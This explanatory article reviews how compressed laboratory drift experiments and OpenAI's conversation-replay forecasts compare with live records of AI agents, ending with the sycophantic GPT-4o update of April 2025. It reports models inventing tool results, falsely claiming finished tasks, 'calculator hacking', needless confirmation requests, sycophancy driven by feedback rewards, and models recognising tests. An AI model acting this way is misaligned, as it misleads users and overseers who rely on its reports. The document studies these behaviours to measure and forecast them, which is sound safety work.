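# Checking compressed drift experiments against records of long-running AI agents

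## What compressed experiments claim, and what a deployment record can check

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses its next action, such as reading a message, looking something up, writing a reply or placing an order. Companies now leave such agents running for weeks or months as shopkeepers, support staff, personal assistants and companions. Over that time, an agent's behaviour can change without anyone intending it. Drift is a change in an AI system's behaviour or apparent goals over its period of use, whether through its context, its memory or retraining. An agent that becomes more accurate has also drifted, though researchers mostly study unwelcome changes.

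Most researchers can't wait half a year to see whether an agent will drift, so they run compressed experiments, which are laboratory runs meant to stand for a much longer deployment. These runs use fewer sessions (continuous stretches of interaction between a user and an agent), faster steps or simulated users. To check whether such a run matches the months it replaces, researchers can compare it with a deployment record, which consists of the logs, measurements and change history of a system in real use.

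### Three routes to drift

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, they point out that information from one session can reach a later one verbatim in the model's context, through an external store, or through the model's weights. Behaviour can shift through any of these routes.

The context is the text a model reads before it writes each reply, and in a long conversation it includes the model's own earlier replies. Suppose a chatbot gives one long answer during an afternoon of cooking questions. The model continues in the style of what it has just read, and by evening it answers a question about boiling an egg with six paragraphs. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, describes the same loop, in which one wordy response sets the precedent for later ones. Opening a new chat usually ends the loop.

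Starting a new chat does not clear an agent's persistent memory, meaning the notes or stored facts it carries from one session to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that periodically rewrites its notes to keep them short. A user mentions liking mild spicy food, and the entry becomes "likes spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food", until the assistant suggests ghost pepper wings. Each rewrite looks like a small error at most.

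Retraining can cause drift because it changes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Suppose users click thumbs-up more readily on replies that praise them, and the provider trains the next version on those clicks. The new version could then flatter even users who never clicked. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known change to have reached users through retraining. A laboratory run that keeps the weights fixed can reproduce drift through context or memory, but not drift through retraining.

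### Why researchers compress

One obvious reason to compress a drift experiment is speed, since the provider may well have replaced the model by the end of a six-month trial. Compression also saves money, because a long-running agent rereads a growing context at every step, which makes the later months the most expensive. It is safer too. It would be hard to justify letting an agent go wrong with real money or a lonely user just to observe it, whereas a simulated user loses nothing. Short tests are no substitute if Rath is right that typical pre-deployment testing runs under 50 turns and, as he estimates from his simulations, catches only a quarter of eventual drift cases.

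A compressed run therefore relies on the claim that, for instance, 50 simulated sessions are equivalent to 50 days of use. That claim assumes that simulated users push the agent in the same directions as real users would, and that drift depends on the number of sessions and hardly at all on the time between them.

The assumption about hours can fail for mechanical reasons, because some memory systems let old notes fade. Lam and colleagues adopt a decay rule in which a note's relevance is exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ), where Δτ is the time since the agent last used the note, η sets how fast notes fade and κ sets the shape of the curve. With κ = 1 and η = 30 days, a note left unused for 50 sessions over 50 days has a relevance of about 0.19, and the system may well discard it. If the same 50 sessions run in five hours, the note's relevance is still 0.99. The laboratory agent may therefore remember something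 that the deployed agent has forgotten, although both have held the same conversations. Lam and colleagues allow Δτ to be measured in either turns or hours, and a compressed run is faithful to such a system only if Δτ is measured in turns.

### Two published figures

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that an agent's behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions with its environment. The survey credits this figure to simulations by Lam and colleagues, which it says modelled drift as a diffusion process, a kind of random wandering away from the starting point. It cautions that the figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because inputs in real use may vary far more or less than simulated ones.

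The paper he cites, by Lam and colleagues, is conceptual. It contains no such simulation, no diffusion model and no figure of 1,000 interactions. It does give a bound on drift. Drift is measured as one minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the agent's current memory and of the true facts, so identical contents score zero. If each rewriting of memory adds an error of at most ε, the drift after T rewritings is at most T·ε. If the system also checks its memory against an unaltered log every N rewritings, and each check brings the error back to a small constant, the drift stays at roughly N·ε however long the agent runs. With an invented ε of 0.001, a thousand unchecked rewritings could produce a drift of 1, while a check every 50 would hold it near 0.05.

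This is an upper bound, and individual errors may partly cancel. The team did not measure ε in any system, so the bound cannot be used to predict when drift will reach a given level. The closest the paper comes to a timescale is a hypothesis, left for others to test, that drift in ungoverned agents will grow roughly linearly over tasks of more than 100 turns. Chu may have had another paper in mind. Until someone finds it, the model, task and measure of divergence behind the thousand-interaction figure are unknown, so a deployment record cannot confirm or refute it.

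Rath reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions in 847 simulated workflows covering business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. He scored each workflow on an index of twelve measures, including how similar the answers to equivalent questions remain, which tools the agents call and how often a human has to override them, and he compared later behaviour with the first 20 interactions. Everything here is simulated, including the agents, which were modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models of 2024. A reader could miss this because the paper's limitations section mentions "observation windows" of up to 18 months.

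Rath's median of 73 interactions is not yet a usable prediction, for two reasons. He equates his runs with 3 to 18 months of operation but gives no number of interactions per day, so 73 interactions might be a morning at a busy call centre or a season at a small firm. He also uses two thresholds. His method counts drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the median is based on a threshold of 0.85. At the early rate of decline he reports, 0.08 points per 50 interactions, an agent starting at his control group's 0.94 would cross 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 120. Anyone checking the claim against real logs would first have to settle which threshold he meant.

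### Direction, size, timing and mechanism

A deployment record can support an experiment's claims about the direction of a change, its size, its timing or shape, and the mechanism behind it. Support for one of these claims is little evidence for the others. For example, a furniture shop might use an agent to handle refunds, and a laboratory team might simulate 50 sessions before the agent starts work. The team measures the share of requests that the agent grants in violation of the shop's policy, and later compares it with the share over 50 days of real use.

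| | 50 simulated sessions | 50 days of use |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | improper refunds rise | improper refunds rise |
| Size | from 2% to 10% of requests | from 2% to 4% of requests |
| Timing | steady climb from the first session | flat for 30 days, then a rise within a week |
| Mechanism | the agent treats old exceptions in its notes as precedents | the same: a copy of the agent with its notes wiped returns to 2% |

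The simulation gets the direction and mechanism right but the size and timing wrong. The error in size can be judged against a no-change baseline, which forecasts that behaviour will stay as it was. The baseline predicts 2% and the simulation 10%, while the record shows 4%, so the baseline misses by two points and the simulation by six. A shop owner deciding how much money to set aside would have done better to ignore the experiment, even though it correctly predicted a problem. If instead a manager had added a line to the agent's instructions on day 30 asking for generosity with holiday returns, and wiping the notes made no difference, the direction would still match, but only by accident.

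Simulations can also predict the direction of a real change fairly well and its size much less accurately. *SimGym* (2026) is not about drift, but it compares simulated behaviour with a measured human shift. Its AI agents browse online shops to predict the results of A/B tests, in which different customers see different versions of a page. In 77% of comparisons, the agents correctly predicted whether human shoppers would add items to their carts more or less often, but the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was only 0.55 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.72). Without memory of their own session, the agents predicted the direction correctly in only 42% of comparisons, no better than chance, and the correlation fell to zero.

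Timing deserves a separate check because the published accounts disagree about how drift grows over time. Lam and colleagues hypothesise a straight line. In Rath's simulations the decline speeds up, from 0.08 index points per 50 interactions early on to 0.19 between the 300th and the 400th. Under ordinary diffusion, the process in Chu's account, drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it slows down. To extrapolate from 100 interactions to 1,000, an experimenter would multiply the drift by ten on the straight line, by about three under diffusion, and by more than ten on Rath's curve. All three curves could fit the first 100 interactions tolerably well.

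Claims about mechanism are the hardest to check against a log, which shows what happened but seldom what would have happened otherwise. Laboratory researchers can intervene to test them. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a transplant experiment on agents that had lived together on a simulated platform. Each transplanted agent kept its persona, the written description of its character, but received another agent's memory store and conversation history. Over the next 24 hours, the transplanted agents behaved like the donors. All 45 passages of narration from one agent and all 43 from the other were closer in wording to the donor's than to those of the agent's own unaltered copy.

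That is good evidence that accumulated history outweighed the persona in this small world. But the experiment involved only one pair of agents, and the researchers moved the memory store and the conversation history together, so we can't separate drift through memory from drift through context. The operator of a real agent could run the same kind of test on a saved copy, moving the memory store and the conversation history one at a time.

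### Looking back and forecasting

A retrospective test checks whether an experiment reproduces a shift that has already happened in deployment. It takes few resources, and for most known incidents it is the only test still available. Its weakness is that the experimenters already know the result, so they can adjust the simulated users, the instructions or the length of the run until the shift appears, often without realizing it. A recent model's training data may also include press coverage of the incident.

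A prospective forecast is a prediction that a team fixes before anyone on it looks at the deployment outcome. The outcome may already be recorded, for example in last spring's logs, as long as nobody on the team has opened them. Using Rath's figures, a firm could predict that its agents' index will fall from 0.94 to about 0.67 over 200 interactions, as his control group's did. Under the no-change baseline, it would stay at 0.94. The firm would also have to choose a scoring rule in advance. Nothing in Rath's paper rules out such a test, but he reports none.

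### Why the record is messy

Researchers can control nearly every condition in a laboratory experiment. The benchmark in *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) uses fixed random seeds to generate the simulated world, the order of events and the users' messages, so that differences between runs reflect the agents' memory rules and little else. A business can't control conditions this closely, because the provider may replace the model in the third month or someone may rewrite the prompt after a complaint. Chen and colleagues repeatedly find in the literature that the scaffold, the software around the model, determines how long a task an agent can complete, often more than the model does. An edit to the scaffold can change behaviour overnight, and the change can look like drift in the logs.

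Operators also step in when things go wrong, so the record understates how far an agent would have drifted unattended. In Rath's simulations, drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, against 0.31 for stable ones. In a live system, each of those interventions would also correct the agent or end its run. The 10% in the table's refund simulation might have been accurate for an agent that no manager was watching.

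Chu classes drift as a threat that has no triggering event and shows up only in monitoring across hundreds of sessions. Over that many sessions, a change history matters as much as the logs. His survey proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that lists, among other things, the model's version, a digital fingerprint of the instructions it loaded and, optionally, one of its initial memory. He designed it for security and presents no working tool. If operators kept such a list for every session, researchers could pick out the stretches of a deployment record in which only the agent's own history changed and compare the experiment with those. Operators of closed models cannot inspect the weights, so they have to rely on the provider to certify the version. Without that certificate, an unannounced update can be mistaken for drift.

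## Replaying ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave

Outsiders who want to check a drift experiment have to cope with missing logs and unannounced updates, but a company that runs its own chatbot does not. Before OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT model, it can forecast how often the model will misbehave, then check the forecast against its logs a few weeks later. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such forecasts did. It covers drift through retraining, from one released model to the next. The whole team works at OpenAI and nobody outside can rerun the analysis on the private logs, so it is important that the researchers registered some of their forecasts before they looked at the results.

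### From an old conversation to a forecast

In replay, a new model receives the opening of a real past conversation and writes the next reply. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT which expenses a freelancer can deduct, then asked about a home office. The researchers keep the conversation through the second question, discard the old model's reply to it and have the new model answer instead. They pick such moments at random from recent traffic, so each kind of request appears about as often in the test as in real use. The share of bad answers among the new replies can therefore serve directly as the forecast.

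An automated audit then searches the regenerated answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team writes and freezes grading instructions for each kind on the list. GPT-5 Thinking applies them to the last reply in each conversation, which gives a rate per 100,000 replies. After the release, it also grades live conversations with the new model. The team can then check whether its list missed any misbehaviour, whether the rates moved in the predicted direction and how close the predicted rates were.

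Eleven of the list's 20 categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate, sexual content and "emotional reliance" (encouraging harmful dependency on the assistant). The other nine mostly cover dishonest conduct, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. All are the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 is the starting point and the forecasts come from the three later models, which gives 60 pairs of a forecast and an observed rate. The study leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most of the data is therefore ordinary chat, with some use of tools such as web search.

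Real conversations have a further advantage over invented scenarios because they are harder to recognise as tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from live use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional test suites, the figure was at least 98.9%.

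### Large changes between releases

OpenAI already had a test set for launch decisions, called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had provoked bad answers in the past. If a new model fails more of these prompts than the old one did, the natural forecast is that this kind of bad answer will become more common. In the categories this set covers, the rate of bad answers changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

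The gap is a little smaller than it looks. Three of the six errors from Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where it recorded a failure rate of zero for every model and so predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the replay got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. Across all 20 categories, including those for which Challenging Prompts has no equivalent, the replay correctly predicted about 84% of changes of this size.

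The predicted direction of change comes from comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. This probably helps, because the comparison can still be right if the simulation misses half of all failures for both.

The best forecast was for "lying about tools", a category in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The replay predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the rate later measured from the logs was 207. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

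### Copying the old rates forward

The forecasts also look good in aggregate. Across the 60 pairs, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median factor error of 1.5, meaning that the median prediction was 1.5 times too high or too low.

Both figures are weak tests because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both fabricated facts in hundreds of replies per 100,000 and produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that keeps this order will correlate well with the outcome, even one that assumes nothing changes. The replay's forecasts correlate with GPT-5.4's published live rates at about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. The median factor error is about 1.5 for both.

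The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Factor error of the forecast | Factor error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
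| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Williams and colleagues' first preregistered hypothesis was that the replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the no-change baseline, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Although the replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the observed counts are under each forecast, so common behaviours affect it most. The replay's losses on fabricated facts cancelled its gains on lying about tools, and its forecast for calculator hacking made its average worse than the baseline's.

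A typing error made the same hypothesis look more promising for a while. The team first registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 had been released, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until a day later. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome but not made before deployment, and the live traffic used to score them dated from March. After opening the results, the researchers noticed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look much worse than it was. The replay had beaten the baseline on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20), but it fell behind once the number was corrected.

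They also found a mistake in their calculation for Challenging Prompts. Correcting it weakened the evidence that replay beats that test set, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. They made the correction after seeing the outcome, so they do not call this result confirmatory. They published this correction and the other one, although both hurt their own method.

The researchers point out that the replay beat the no-change baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and lost in six of the nine that changed less. In the first group, the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before the release which categories will fall into that group. The replay can warn of a change, which a no-change forecast never can, but it tends to give worse estimates for behaviours whose rates change little. For harassment, the replay's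 forecast was well below GPT-5.2's live rate, but the actual rate rose slightly.

### Two sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the logs showed 35.2. The forecast was lower than GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0, but the actual rate was about three times as high.

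To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself, for which the team already knew the live rate. The model and the conversations were the same as in live use, so apart from chance, any gap between this run and the live rate came from the test environment, such as a tool that behaved differently. The team then compared this run with the real forecast, in which GPT-5.4 had continued conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. Both runs used the same environment, so the gap between them came from the conversations.

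The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software behind live ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the next forecasts should be much better, but the paper includes no ChatGPT forecasts made with the repaired software to test this. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI again estimated rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic before release, so the company has another set of forecasts to check.

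Part of the problem may be that tools fail more often in live use than in replays. In the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter says that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. The commenter thinks this is why models mentioned being tested less often in replays without simulated tools than in live use.

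A faithful environment is much harder to build for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which read or change something outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

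A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the stand-in had no extra help, this judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. The team then gave the stand-in the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the judge's error rate to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

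When the team replayed GPT-5.4's Codex sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. This is evidence only that the replay environment is realistic. The researchers also forecast GPT-5.5's rates, but did not compare them with live figures from after its release. Forecasts for agents therefore still haven't been tested against live data, as the ChatGPT forecasts have.

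### The emotional-reliance miss

The replay predicted 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies, a little below GPT-5.2's 12.6, but the rate in the logs was 32.1. For studying long-term use, this failure is more interesting than the one on calculator hacking, because we would expect dependency to grow over weeks. The replay may have missed the increase because it regenerates one reply at a time.

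The published figures are not enough to determine the cause of this miss. Differences between the old and new conversations can account for a factor of at most 2.5, the largest such error in any category, but the forecast was off by a factor of three. So at least a small part of the miss came from the environment or from chance. The rest could be due to users growing closer to the new model, different users, or different topics. The researchers do not examine the category separately. The no-change baseline missed by almost as much, so neither method would have warned OpenAI of the rise.

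### Changes within a single deployment

Each model's live rate changes during deployment, though the comparison between releases treats it as one number. Williams and colleagues followed weekly rates for the three earlier models and found that in the median category the rate varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. The change of model mattered more only for the largest variations, those above the 75th percentile.

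This is the closest the study comes to measuring drift during use, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before every conversation) and made other adjustments during that time, which the researchers name as a confounder. The mix of users and topics also changes, for instance around holidays.

Some of the variation must also be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over roughly seven weeks, or fewer than 30,000 a week. A category with a rate of 11 per 100,000 then produces about three bad replies in a typical week, and a week with six looks as if the rate has doubled. For the rarer categories, a laboratory team trying to reproduce the weekly curve would mostly be fitting noise.

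The researchers sampled conversations from a long stretch of past traffic, and they now think the most recent weeks would have worked better for forecasting. The live figures for GPT-5.4 cover only the two weeks that began seven days after its release. A forecast that holds for those two weeks may not hold for the fourth month, and the team does not claim that it would.

### Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour

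Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not know about it when it released the model. The team later ran its automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. The audit could find it even if the old conversations contained no calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 produced it in the regenerated replies.

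The researchers detected calculator hacking retrospectively, already knowing what there was to find. It was also an easy target, because no other misaligned behaviour in their forecasts was as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. They describe the result as limited evidence from one fairly prevalent behaviour. The GPT-5.4 forecast was worst for calculator hacking, so a replay may reveal that a behaviour exists and still be useless for estimating how common it is.

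The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, the team can rule out new kinds that occur in more than about three replies per 100,000, if the audit notices everything that turns up at least ten times. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for those.

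### Forecasts from public conversations

Because researchers outside OpenAI have no access to its logs, the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of the three later models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

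That is better than one might expect from conversations that are two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in live use. An outside auditor with access to the model could therefore have discovered the behaviour without private data.

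An outsider would also have to grade the answers without seeing the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader can read. Grading without the reasoning raised the average factor error from 2.5 to 3.1 for categories of dishonest conduct, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. We can't learn much from such conversations about an assistant that has worked with the same person for months.

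### One reply at a time

The private data has the same limitation in a milder form, because a replay regenerates only one reply. Suppose a new model is slightly more eager to agree than its predecessor. In live use, the user might respond by confiding more, the model would continue in the tone of its own earlier messages, and after 40 turns the conversation could have gone in a direction the old model would never have taken it. The replay would include only the new model's first, slightly more agreeable reply, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the user never reacts to the new one.

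The error split gives some indirect evidence about this. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, the openings did contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. The difference between that run and the forecast, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, therefore includes any effect that built up within those chats. It also includes changes in what people asked about, and the two could partly cancel. Still, this suggests that build-up within a single chat was modest for these 20 categories, averaged over all the sampled traffic. An effect confined to a few very long conversations would hardly show in such an average.

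Williams and colleagues do not discuss persistent memory, which can let effects build up across chats. If the replay left out the assistant's notes about a user, the notes' effect would count as an environment error. If it included them, they would be notes that had accumulated under the old model. Either way, the new model would not have had months to write its own notes.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They give no figures, and OpenAI lists multi-turn simulation as a possible area for future work. The experiments tested whether extra turns improve a forecast of the average rate across all conversations, most of which are presumably short and unremarkable. Extra turns might not improve that forecast even if behaviour changed a great deal over long relationships.

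Long tasks cause similar problems. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that its existing tests had missed failures that appeared during internal use of a long-running model, and that tests rebuilt from those failures led to safer behaviour later.

### Simulated customers at a bank

An alternative is to simulate the user as well, so that the conversation can develop. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) does this for a customer-service agent at Nubank, a digital bank, which answers questions about the delivery of payment cards. A language model plays the customer and responds to what the agent writes, and invented tool results replace those from the bank's real systems. The simulator, Snowglobe, is made by Guardrails AI, where two of the paper's authors work.

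Four versions of the agent had already served real customers, so the team could compare simulated conversations with real ones. For each version, it used 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. A language model applied the same five pass-or-fail checks to both sets, such as whether the agent had verified what the customer told it. The scores are the average share of checks failed.

| Version of the agent | Simulated | Live |
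|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.297 |

The simulation identified the best version (4) and the worst (2) and swapped the other two. Its correlation with the live scores was 0.74, which the team calls high, though it can't mean very much with only four versions. The simulation ordered five of the six pairs correctly, and a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. But a simpler simulator, in which a language model played the customer without Snowglobe's planning, had a correlation of -0.09 and ranked the best version last.

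The simulation predicted the direction of changes between versions better than their size, as *SimGym* also found with online shoppers. It got the direction right for all three changes. But from version 1 to version 2, the simulated failure score rose by 0.225 and the live score by 0.029, so the simulation exaggerated the increase almost eightfold. It also exaggerated the recovery in version 3 about threefold and predicted only half of the improvement in version 4. Alcobaça and colleagues do not compare their simulation with a no-change baseline. That baseline, which uses each version's live score as the forecast for the next, would have missed by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.050 for the simulation.

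One likely reason is that the simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. The median simulated customer typed 111 words in the whole conversation, compared with 19 for the median real customer, and the median number of customer messages was six instead of three. Seven of the bank's experts looked at 100 conversations without being told which were real, and correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones. The extra text would be a serious flaw in a drift experiment, because an agent that reads about six times as much from each customer would be drifting in a quite different context.

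Nubank then used the simulator to choose between candidates for a successor agent and tested the winner on live customers. In an A/B test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent, and the satisfaction score, which can range from -100 to 100, was 36.7 points higher. A later test of a different underlying model, which the team had also screened in simulation, raised the share of self-service by another 8.8 percentage points, while satisfaction barely changed. These results support the team's choices, but the rejected candidates were never tested on customers, so nobody knows whether the simulation ruled out any good ones. The successor also handles a wider range of requests than the old agent, which may account for some of the gain.

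Alcobaça and colleagues state that their method does not test persistent state, because each simulated conversation runs in its own sandbox. If the agent kept notes on a customer who wrote three times about the same lost card, the simulation would not show how the first two conversations affected the third.

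## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and attempts to reproduce it

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, which then ran in ChatGPT, partly on users' reactions. The new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Replayed conversations and simulated customers test a fixed model, but to reproduce this episode a laboratory has to compress a loop in which a company collects feedback from its users, trains the next version on it and releases that version to the same users.

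### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The table combines the dates in the second post with The Decoder's report on the rollback, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to roll out the update |
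| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model's behaviour falls short of its expectations and, late at night, changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Chief executive Sam Altman announces that free users have the old version back and that paying users will follow that day |

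According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Users had little warning of this. The release note, quoted by the technology site BGR, mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds.

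OpenAI produces such an update by post-training, which adjusts a model that has already learned to predict text. It first trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of reply more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight given to each signal affects the model's final behaviour.

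OpenAI says the April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory, and fresher data. The feedback change added a training reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that a user's stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so broadly.

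OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The two posts do not include the weights of the reward signals or any of the data, and OpenAI does not describe a training run that left out one of the changes. The explanation is therefore an informed opinion, and only OpenAI could have tested it.

OpenAI's two posts leave it unclear how new the feedback signal was. In the first, OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models in general. In the second, it describes the clicks as an additional reward signal introduced with this update. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows the title of OpenAI's second post, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the clicks in this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. If earlier versions had already learned from clicks in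 some other form, the April update increased the influence of a signal already in use, and an experiment that compares training with and without clicks would make the wrong comparison.

### Why the tests before launch looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed prompts without real users, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly made sycophancy part of their testing. None of the evaluations that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called that the wrong decision.

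The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well on those measures however it gets them.

OpenAI has given no rate of sycophantic replies before, during or after the update, so an experiment that predicts a rise from 10% to 15% matches the record as well as one that predicts a rise from 10% to 60%. The direction of the change is clear, but OpenAI's explanation of the mechanism is an early assessment.

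The timing is better documented. The behaviour arrived with one update rather than gradually over months of use, so a graph of sycophancy over time would show a step. Because retraining caused it, simulated sessions with the old model could not reproduce it. The record of the new weights is also short, because the system prompt changed on the Sunday night and the logs from Monday onwards mix two versions of the model. OpenAI says that the new prompt quickly removed much of the harm, but Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that prompting cannot undo sycophancy once fine-tuning has put it into the weights.

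The news site eWeek reported that the sycophancy seemed to stem from an earlier GPT-4o update, on 27 March. OpenAI also says that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The model may therefore have already been too sycophantic before the April update.

### How a small weight can tip the balance

An invented example shows how a new reward signal could have this effect. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter the user. The flattering reply scores d points lower than the honest one on the main reward and u points higher on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply gets the higher total reward when w·u > (1 − w)·d, or equivalently when w > d/(d + u).

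If the main reward penalizes flattery by d = 0.3 and user feedback favors it by u = 0.9, the flattering reply wins once feedback has more than 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, of the total weight. At a feedback weight of 0.20, it loses by 0.06 points, so a developer sees no problem even though users favor flattery three times as strongly as the main reward penalizes it. At 0.30, it wins by 0.06.

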